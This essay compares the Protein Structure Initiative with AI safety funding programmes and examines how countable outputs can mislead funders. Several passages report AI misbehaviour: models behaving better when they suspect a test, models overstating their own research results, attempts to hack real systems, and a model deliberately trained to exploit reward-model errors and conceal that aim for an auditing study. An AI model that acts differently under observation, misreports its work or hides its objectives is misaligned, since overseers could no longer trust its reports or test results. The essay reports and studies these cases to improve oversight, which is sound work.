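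Adversarial distortion happens when people exploit the measure for their own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a real case from 1989 in which a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

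There is little sign of cheating at the PSI. The centres did list some structures from before the programme, which slightly inflated the early totals. But the NIGMS panel had access to the centres' internal progress website and complained about the goals, not about cheating. The PSI's advisers visited every large and specialised centre in spring 2007 and came away "very encouraged", according to NIGMS. The centres were honestly pursuing the goal NIGMS had set, so better auditing would not have made the structures more useful.

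### The rewards in ordinary laboratories

Incentives remain even when a funder stops counting. Most structural biologists work for credit, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. Hill and Stein examined how this affects quality, using the PDB because it records how well each structure fits the experimental data.

The researchers predicted how many citations each protein's structure would attract, then compared proteins with high predictions (the 90th percentile) to proteins with low ones (the 10th). Structures of the high-prediction proteins were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Adjusting for the proteins' complexity made little difference.

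The pattern was weaker among structural genomics groups, which did better work than other laboratories on the most promising proteins. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971 improving rushed structures.

These results cover structural genomics worldwide, not just the PSI. They suggest that structural genomics avoided one distortion common elsewhere in the field. They also fit the multitask model, because anyone could check technical quality.

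### Paying universities by the paper

Governments have tried similar rewards on a larger scale by tying university funding to publications. The best-known case is Australia, which added publications to its funding formula in the mid-1990s. Each paper then earned a university between $761 and $1,061, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*.

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia's share of the world's indexed papers had risen by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth place among eleven countries. In a companion paper, *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, she found that the largest increase was in journals with relatively low impact.

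But Australia had fallen to tenth place by 1993, before the formula existed, so the formula cannot have caused that fall. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and rejected Butler's main conclusions.

Research on other countries is also mixed. Checchi et al. (2019) write that earlier studies generally found more papers after such reforms, though the effect of funding was hard to isolate. The studies reached no consensus on quality. Shin, Shim and colleagues (2025) found generally positive results in *Performance-based research funding and its impacts on research performance*, a review of 33 articles on 11 countries. Systems in which peer reviewers used metrics did better than those based on peer review or publication statistics alone.

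The evidence that researchers respond to a sharp cut-off is clearer. Many universities in middle-income countries pay rewards for papers in Q1 journals, the top quarter in a widely used ranking. In *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* (2026), Nattavudh Powdthavee examined 149,402 publications from Thailand, which reformed its higher education system in 2019. Papers clustered just above the Q1 boundary only after the reform. Singapore, which has no such explicit rewards, showed no similar pattern.

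Powdthavee estimates that the cluster contained about 1,575 extra papers from 2020 to 2025, at a cost of 39 million baht. Those papers make up only about 1% of the publications in the study, and choosing a journal just above the line does not make the research worse. These studies are good evidence that researchers respond to what a funder counts, but much weaker evidence that the quality of their work falls.

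### Why counting worked for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, also measured its progress by a count. Its laboratories set out to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. The project was a clear success. NIGMS (2007) wrote that it created the PSI to expand the genome project's impact and value. The two programmes differed in ways that made a count much safer for the genome project.

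| Condition | Human Genome Project | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| A finite total | About three billion bases | No agreed total |
| A uniform unit | One base | One structure, whether of a small bacterial protein or a large complex |
| A quality standard | At most one error in 10,000 bases | Standard measures of how well a structure fits the data |
| Immediate users | Biologists searching for genes | Modellers and structural biologists, but few others |

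The finite total mattered most, because it limits what anyone can gain by choosing easy items. Suppose only 50 easy items and 10 hard ones exist in the worked example. The budget of 100 then covers all of them, and a preference for easy items affects only the order in which they are done. The genome project did leave some of the hardest work undone, but everyone knew roughly how much was missing. Its laboratories could not read the most repetitive stretches of DNA, about 8% of the genome, which other scientists finished only in 2022.

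Nobody could say how much of the work on protein structures was done, because the answer depended on the unit. A supporter could therefore say that the job was nearly done, and a critic that it had hardly started. The NIGMS panel counted sequence clusters and put coverage at about 3%. A few years later, *1,000 structures and more from the MCSG* reported that 5,699 of the 11,912 families in the Pfam database (48%) had a structure. The families without one were generally small, so those with a structure accounted for 88% of the family assignments in fully sequenced genomes.

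DNA bases also differ in value, since most human DNA does not code for proteins. The Human Genome Project intended to read all of it, so these differences mattered little. But the PSI could solve the structures of only a small fraction of proteins, so its choice of proteins was very important.

A quality standard prevents people from raising the count by doing worse work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often include penalties for delay, while contracts for home renovation seldom do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check the quality. The PSI could specify and check quality about as well as the genome project could.

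When people use a project's output right away, its managers can learn whether it is useful without relying on the count. The genome project's laboratories agreed in 1996 to release new sequence within a day, and biologists searching for disease genes used it immediately. If the data had been useless to them, the project would have found out within months. Most biologists never looked at the PSI's structures, so NIGMS could infer little from their silence until it asked for comments in 2007.

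The genome project met all four conditions, so its success alone cannot show whether a programme needs all of them. But NIGMS could have checked whether the PSI met them before making the first awards. The organisers of its 1999 workshop had already admitted that their estimate of the total might be wrong.

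## Which AI safety outputs are easy to count, and what do the counts miss?

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They work at universities, non-profits and the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A directed AI safety programme could easily count six outputs: papers, benchmarks, explained components of AI models, software proved secure, research tasks that AI agents finish, and people trained. Counting worked for the human genome partly because the bases were uniform and finite, and biologists were waiting for them. None of the six outputs has all three features, though software proved secure comes fairly close.

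### Papers

In *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Annual output roughly quadrupled over those years but was still only about 2% of AI research. Growth on that scale was decent evidence that more people were working on the subject, because a paper usually took somebody months, although some authors may just have started using a fashionable label.

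Some of the clearest figures on paper counts come from STOC, a theoretical computer science conference that now publishes a list of its submissions. In November 2026 the list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 entries, up from about 800 at earlier editions, even though the programme committee had limited each author to five submissions. The committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It also asked for a video in which an author explains the work.

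Some of the extra papers probably contain real advances, since AI now proves new theorems, but somebody has to check them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. A count made on the day of release would have included all three withdrawn manuscripts.

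*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) bears on whether a funder could automate the checking too. It tested papers that AI agents had researched and written, and concluded that an automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A different form of review, which covered both the text of each paper and the files behind it, exposed three kinds of failure.

Papers also vary widely, yet a workshop note and a three-year study each count as one. There is also no total number of papers to work towards. Many of the most useful safety results of 2026 came out as posts on company and non-profit websites, so a count of journal and conference papers would miss them.

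### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A programme can count the benchmarks it has published or report that models' scores on them are rising. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether rising scores on safety benchmarks showed anything more than models becoming more capable.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the tests on the same scale, they had a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. That weighting is a list of numbers called PC₁, and a model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its results:

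capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, the researchers used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 100% when two rankings agree exactly and about zero when they are unrelated. For example, if five models rank A, B, C, D, E by capability and A, C, B, E, D by safety, the correlation is 80%.

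Developers were using MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. MT-Bench scores how well a model handles conversations, and Chatbot Arena has members of the public vote for the better of two answers. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with general ability, and Chatbot Arena scores had a 62.1% correlation. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment benchmarks looked much like further tests of ability. Their scores correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing used in training.

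Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for the danger that a developer could train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including some that measure sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, correlated less with general ability. The researchers warned that a benchmark with a low correlation was not necessarily good, because what it measured, though different from general ability, might be unimportant.

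A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models cause fewer accidents, that is good news, but it isn't an achievement of the safety programme, because developers would have built more capable models anyway. Chandonia and Brenner ran into a similar problem with the PSI when they found that other laboratories solved fewer new families as the centres solved more. In both cases, the count doesn't measure how much of the result the programme caused.

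The study is old for this field, and its models were far weaker than those of 2026. A newer problem is that models can notice when they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind highlighted a case from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its ordinary test results had therefore made it look a little safer than it was.

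METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), was about the ability to do AI research, but a safety benchmark that every new model passes would be no more informative than an ability test they all pass.

Developers consult benchmarks before releasing a model. But anyone can write a new one, so a programme that counted benchmarks could raise its total indefinitely by making small changes to existing tests.

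### Explained components of a model

A neural network consists of a vast number of simple units, called neurons. Their settings come from training, so even the model's developers don't know in advance what each one does. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and for several years their usual approach was to train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable concept.

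Features are easy to count. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million of them from one model. They chose the size of the set before training, and they also trained sets of one million and four million on the same model. In the largest set, about 65% of the features never became active on a sample of text, which leaves around 12 million. The number of features therefore depended largely on the size they chose, not on how much anyone had understood.

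Researchers also reported how much of the model's performance survived when they replaced its real activity with the autoencoder's version. A common formula was

share recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal prediction error, Lₛ is the error with the replacement, and L₀ is the error if the activity is simply deleted. Take an invented model with L = 2.0, Lₛ = 2.3 and L₀ = 12. The formula gives 97%, which sounds almost complete. But deleting the activity wrecks the model, so nearly any replacement looks good by comparison.

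Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the same results look much worse by measuring them in computing power. When a model's error is already low, each further reduction takes far more computing power than the last. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that the usual scoring gave "misleadingly big numbers", and Nanda thought that researchers did not know how to evaluate autoencoders. Bushnaq's estimate relied on extrapolation, and Nanda noted that the right curve is hard to find, but the usual scoring still makes the autoencoders look better than they are.

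The large interpretability teams have since changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems, with experiments to check its progress. Earlier that year, the team had found that a much simpler technique was better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests. Counting features could not have revealed this, because finding out whether they help requires comparing them with another method on a task.

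In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output may miss problems. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attempts to hack real systems. Full explanation had also proved difficult, while monitors running on Anthropic's systems already used tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not consider those tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

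This looks a lot like NIGMS's redesign of the PSI in 2010, when the program shifted from covering protein families to working on questions biologists were asking. Anthropic's team now has users inside the company who are waiting for its results.

But some researchers think the field gave up on full explanation too early. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons make sense by themselves and that researchers did not need to extract features. His paper *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits an early image model in which almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

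If Cammarata is right, interpretability would have a more natural unit and a finite total, because a model has a fixed number of neurons. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) found the work careful but noted that nobody outside the big companies could tell whether the techniques worked on those companies' private designs. testingthewaters also quoted one of Goodfire's supporting figures, that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small percentage rise in error can mean a large loss of ability.

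Even with a complete list of explained neurons, researchers might not be able to predict what a model will do in a situation nobody has tried. Similarly, the PSI's structures described proteins but did not necessarily show what those proteins do.

### Software proved secure

AI can now find and exploit flaws in software, so one way to limit the harm is to remove the flaws. Formal verification goes further than testing by producing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years.

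Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs libraries on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether anything crashes. Random testing cannot cover every input, since there are more than 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes. The two companies turned each test into a statement about every input up to a certain size, and Claude proved it.

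The statements and their limits are both precise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives most of the details in the table. An entry point is a place where a test feeds data into a library.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| Crashes, memory errors and failed built-in checks | Wrong results that set off none of these |
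| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Code that a program can reach only in other ways |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Other processors, and errors in the model itself |
| The corrected code, where Claude had to fix bugs first | Copies in use that still have the bugs |

Several of these gaps matter in practice. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, not RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an end-to-end proof for one x86 program and says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used. Another gap is logic bugs, where a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says these rarely cause the failures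 that automated tools look for.

A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something important. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list could be proved never to crash and always to produce ordered output. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Keles (2026), an enthusiast for the technology, makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, arguing that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that software with that label can still have bugs.

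The length of the proofs reached the headlines, but it was the least informative number. Smith (2026) put it in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles gives it as a billion lines. The difference hardly matters, because a longer proof of the same property protects nobody any better, and a shorter one would be easier to read.

The project did produce bug fixes that people could use straight away. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. A fix helps once the library's maintainers accept it and users update. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* therefore recommends verifying small, widely used libraries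 with "concrete plans for adoption of the verified code".

Of the six outputs, this one is most like the genome project. OSS-Fuzz covers a list of projects, so a programme could report what share of them it has finished. Anthropic has published the statements it could not prove as well as many of those it could. The users already exist. But libraries vary enormously in size and importance, so a programme that counted them would have the same reason the PSI had to do the easy ones first.

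### Research tasks that AI agents finish

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing its mistakes. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety research. A safety programme with many agents could soon report thousands of finished tasks a week.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's study of its own research, estimates that in October agents finished 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI reported. But the researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents.

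A change of that kind can have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose agents finish 50% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If a third of the tasks are easy, the success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and choose easy tasks 90% of the time, it rises to 46%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's agents undoubtedly did improve between March and October, but the success rate alone doesn't show how much of an increase comes from better agents and how much from better choices of tasks.

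OpenAI's report also lists changes in lines of code and research experiments as outputs. Two months earlier, the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that overall progress probably would not keep pace with such figures, since research has many other bottlenecks. The researchers interviewed for the November report complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement, but they credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key ideas for training the company's newest model.

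Two outside tests covered whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen it. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was 15% of the improvement from the human method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

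In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two questions and one technique are small samples, but each experiment would have added plenty of code and completed runs to an activity count without producing the research that the people setting the task had wanted.

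The evidence on the other side is about overall speed. METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access and estimated that its models' benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.)

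These findings conflict less than they seem to. The models in Epoch's experiment were older than the best ones available to the companies that autumn, and agents can speed up research a great deal without being able to run a project alone. METR also measured progress on clearly defined tasks, where agents do best, while much safety research has less definite goals. It is easier to check whether a change makes a model better at mathematics than whether it makes the model honest when nobody is watching. So agents will probably speed up capabilities work more than safety work, and the number of finished tasks could rise quickly while safety falls further behind.

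### People trained

Fellowships recruit people from other fields and pair them with experienced researchers for a few months, in the hope that they stay. MATS, one of the largest, surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, either for an organisation or independently. Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

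This is better than counting graduates, since it shows what they did next. But only 72 people replied, 46% of those who had taken part, and people who have left a field may be less inclined to answer. The possible range is wide:

- A 46% response rate implies about 157 participants in all.
- 78% of 72 is 56 people in alignment research.
- If nobody who ignored the survey was doing such research, the true share is 56/157, or 36%.
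- If all 85 of them were, it is 141/157, or 90%.

The real share is probably well inside those limits. It is harder to tell how many fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship, because MATS selects applicants who are already keen and able, and some of them would have entered another way. The survey also relied on people's own descriptions of their work and could not show whether the research was good.

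People are the least uniform of the six units. One graduate might start an important research group while fifty others make modest contributions, and an average would hide this. Employers are clearly waiting for good researchers, though what they want from them may be changing. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Fellowships designed around skills that agents have since acquired could keep meeting their targets for several years before anyone noticed the change in demand.

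### Why count at all?

All six counts are quick to collect compared with the alternatives. NIGMS's 2007 assessment of the PSI took months, whereas a fellowship can count its graduates in an afternoon.

Counts are also hard to fake by reputation. A famous laboratory can give an impressive talk about a research agenda, but it cannot claim 123 verified libraries without producing proofs that others can check. An unknown group can use the same kind of evidence to show what it has done. In Epoch's experiment, for example, the models' own reports overstated how well the new techniques worked, as the measured scores revealed.

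Counts are most useful early on. When NIGMS started the PSI, nobody knew whether an automated pipeline could solve protein structures, so the first few hundred were informative. The 123 libraries were informative too, because until recently verification on that scale would have taken far too much expert time. Once a programme has shown that it can produce something, we learn much less from the next thousand items.

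### Where the comparison with proteins breaks down

Most AI safety outputs become outdated much faster than protein structures do. A structure that a PSI centre deposited in 2003 is as accurate now as it was then, and DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 on it fifteen years later. But a benchmark loses its value when every model passes it, and an explanation of one model's neurons may not apply to its successor. Supporters of a safety programme would therefore find it harder to defend unused outputs by saying that somebody might need them eventually. Methods may last longer, as they did at the PSI.

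Each PSI structure also cost tens of thousands of dollars, even at the end of the initiative, and the experimental data behind it were hard to invent, which limited how far a centre could inflate its total. AI has largely removed that limit for papers, code and benchmarks, so a count that seemed reasonable when a programme began could become meaningless within a year or two.

Unlike proteins, AI models may also react to being studied. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would elsewhere, even if nobody at the programme is dishonest. The PSI's staff chose easy targets, but the targets couldn't act to improve a measurement. Adversarial distortion, of which the PSI had little, is therefore a much bigger danger in AI safety.

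Finally, partial progress often helps less in defence than in solving protein structures. If a centre solved structures for half of the large protein families, biologists could use them without waiting for the rest. But proving that half of a computer system's libraries are free of memory errors may give it much less than half the protection, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can look for it in the other half.

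## How could a directed AI safety programme set better targets?

Several funders run large AI safety programmes, and few of them promise a fixed number of outputs. Most promise either milestones, which are results due by a certain date, or that people outside the team will use the work. These targets are harder to inflate than a count of papers, but they can go wrong in other ways.

### What current programmes promise

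Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. Its first aim was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check other AI agents against mathematical safety guarantees before those agents ran something like a power grid. Some teams would develop the theory, others would develop the software, and one non-profit would get £18 million to build the specialised AI.

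ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for teams to write the software, offered £14.2 million over 27–30 months. Each team agreed quarterly milestones with ARIA and faced a "go/no-go" decision after a year, which could end its project. ARIA planned to judge the core software by whether it met the requirements of the programme's theorists, and the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme. This gave the people who needed the software a say in whether it was good. Biologists mostly had no such say at the PSI. But ARIA also funded these users, so their approval doesn't show that anyone outside the programme wants the software.

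ARIA never chose the non-profit. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he thought ARIA would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed soon afterwards. ARIA had planned for the winner to report against technical milestones until the end of 2027. A team could have met all of them while building abilities that general-purpose models were about to acquire anyway.

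ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on uses such as energy and drug supply, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for software components with machine-checked proofs of security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for proposals, divides the work into eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, then a separate "red team" tries to break it for a week. In the last week the builders study the attacks and agree a new target with ARIA. The criteria for success include how much the component protects, how realistic the assumed attacks are, how well the component survives the red team and whether anyone is likely to adopt it, but not the number of components produced.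 ARIA calls adoption by end users "the programme's ultimate test of success".

By late 2026 ARIA was reviewing further proposals in quarterly batches, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page still listed the first teams as to be announced.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was less directive with its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers proposed the projects themselves. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund had £27 million, or about £450,000 per project.

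Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI pays each team monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. This protects public money, but it also gives researchers a reason to propose milestones they are sure to reach. Because the milestones are set for individual projects, all 60 teams could meet theirs without AISI learning whether alignment had become easier.

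UK AISI had promised another round for the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

Researchers from the AISI team that ran the fund have since helped start Resolution, a non-profit that wants better reasons to believe that an AI system which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. It hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years and to automate much of its research. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on what Resolution called "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". These measure inputs to the research, and a growing organisation can meet them without learning anything about alignment. The founders are aware of the danger, and wrote that the key to automating their field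 is "knowing the difference between apparent progress and real progress".

### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit, run like a start-up, that works on one engineering problem holding back a field. Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to create FROs (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025), and it has launched ten, according to FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork*. In April 2026, ARIA announced the first two FROs in Britain, neither of which works on AI safety (ARIA, 2026).

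An FRO's goal can describe what other people will be able to do. For example, E11 Bio, one of Convergent's FROs, is trying to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold. Neuroscientists can check that against what they pay themselves, and mapping many easy brains would not bring E11 Bio closer to the goal.

The FRO closest to AI safety is probably the one that develops Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean FRO has switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field is changing too quickly for yearly ones. From September 2026 to February 2027, it aims to turn its prototypes into "tools people rely on for real work". That is a good aim, but it is vague enough that people could disagree in February about whether it was met.

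Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* proposes an FRO that would use AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. The case for the work is strong, since memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in the older code. But the FRO's headline goal, to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, is an output count.

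### Start with a request

Few biologists were waiting for the proteins that the PSI's centres chose. A safety programme could start from requests by named people, such as the staff at an AI company who decide whether to release a model, a regulator who has to check the company's safety claims, or the maintainer of a software library. Each request would state which decision the result would inform and when the result is needed. The requester should also contribute something, perhaps a week of staff time each quarter or access to a model, because a request made without any contribution is weak evidence of need.

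Consulting users takes time that can be wasted. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who worked in drug supply chains to find out where AI could safely help them. ARIA then cancelled the follow-on round for such projects, for reasons unrelated to the interviews.

Users may also ask for the wrong things. An AI company that requests safety tests for its own models has a reason to choose tests they will pass. Regulators tend to ask about harms that their laws already cover. Users also can't request data for a purpose they haven't imagined, so no drug company in 2000 would have asked the PSI for data to train AlphaFold.

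Requests should therefore not control the whole budget. A programme might reserve a quarter of it for problems that its own researchers choose, provided they write down beforehand what they expect to find and what result would make them stop. It could also seek requests from people with opposing interests, such as the company that sells a model and the insurer that would pay if the model caused harm. The list would still be imperfect, but the person who made a mistaken request could at least explain it.

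### Fix the total before counting

The PSI's supporters and critics disagreed about how much of the job was done because they measured progress against different totals. A safety programme can avoid some of this disagreement by publishing a finite list of targets before it starts work.

One of the example targets in ARIA's cybersecurity call comes close. It concerns SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to remote servers. A team would first verify the code that reads incoming data, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in. A more ambitious version would add the code that runs several sessions over one connection, and the final goal would be a complete replacement server. Public standards define the parts of SSH, so anyone can see how much is finished and what is missing.

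Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* sets its target in lines of code, which is a less useful unit. A million-line library that seldom handles outside data would count a hundred times as much as a 10,000-line library that opens files from untrusted sources, though attackers would probably prefer to exploit the second. The proposal does limit the project to widely used, under-resourced libraries with a history of severe flaws. A ranked list of those libraries would be a safer target than a number of lines, because the team would have to report which libraries it had skipped.

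In a fast-moving field, a fixed list soon goes out of date. Suppose a programme has dealt with 40 of 50 listed components, or 80%, when new kinds of attack add another 50. Its coverage drops to 40% through no fault of its own. The programme should report its coverage of both the old and new lists, and change the list only on dates set in advance. Otherwise its managers could quietly drop the hard items whenever they fell behind.

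Some research has no finite total to measure coverage against. Nobody can list every way a model might deceive its users, so a programme that studies deception shouldn't claim to have covered any percentage of them.

### Publish failures and allow for difficulty

The PSI's centres dropped proteins that stalled, and their database of methods was least complete for the proteins that had failed. A safety programme should publish every target it attempts, the reason for any failure and roughly what the attempt cost. Then other teams can avoid repeating failed attempts, and reviewers can see whether the programme succeeded only on the easy targets.

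The programme can also give more credit for harder tasks. For example, outsiders could estimate each task's chance of success, p, before the work starts, and a success could earn 1/p points.

- Ten attempts at tasks with an 80% chance produce about eight successes worth 1.25 points each, or 10 points.
- Ten attempts at tasks with a 20% chance produce about two successes worth 5 points each, also 10 points.

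If every attempt costs the same, the team no longer gains anything by choosing easy tasks. If hard attempts cost three times as much, they have to earn three times the points. The team can still gain from inaccurate estimates: when outsiders rate a task's chance of success at 20% and the team knows it is really 60%, each attempt earns 3 points on average, and the team will look for more tasks like it.

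Difficult tasks also aren't always valuable. The PSI's novelty rule favoured proteins that nobody was studying, and a bonus for difficulty could likewise lead engineers to work on hard problems that don't matter. So the programme should use difficulty weights only to compare tasks that have passed some other test of usefulness, such as a serious request.

Publishing failures is risky in security work because attackers can use a list of the components whose proofs failed to decide where to look for flaws. The programme could withhold the details until the maintainers have had time to fix the code, but it should still include the failures in its totals immediately.

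### Test on cases the makers have not seen

The PSI's centre leaders helped write the measures of their own success, and no target covered what biologists had learned. A fair test of usefulness is hard to design, but *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that provides a model for one part of AI safety.

The researchers deliberately trained a language model to have a bad objective. AI companies often train a model by having a second one, called a reward model, score its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained their model on made-up documents that described these mistakes, and then trained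 it to exploit most of them. It also exploited some of the others, which suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its training data and its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and did not find the objective.

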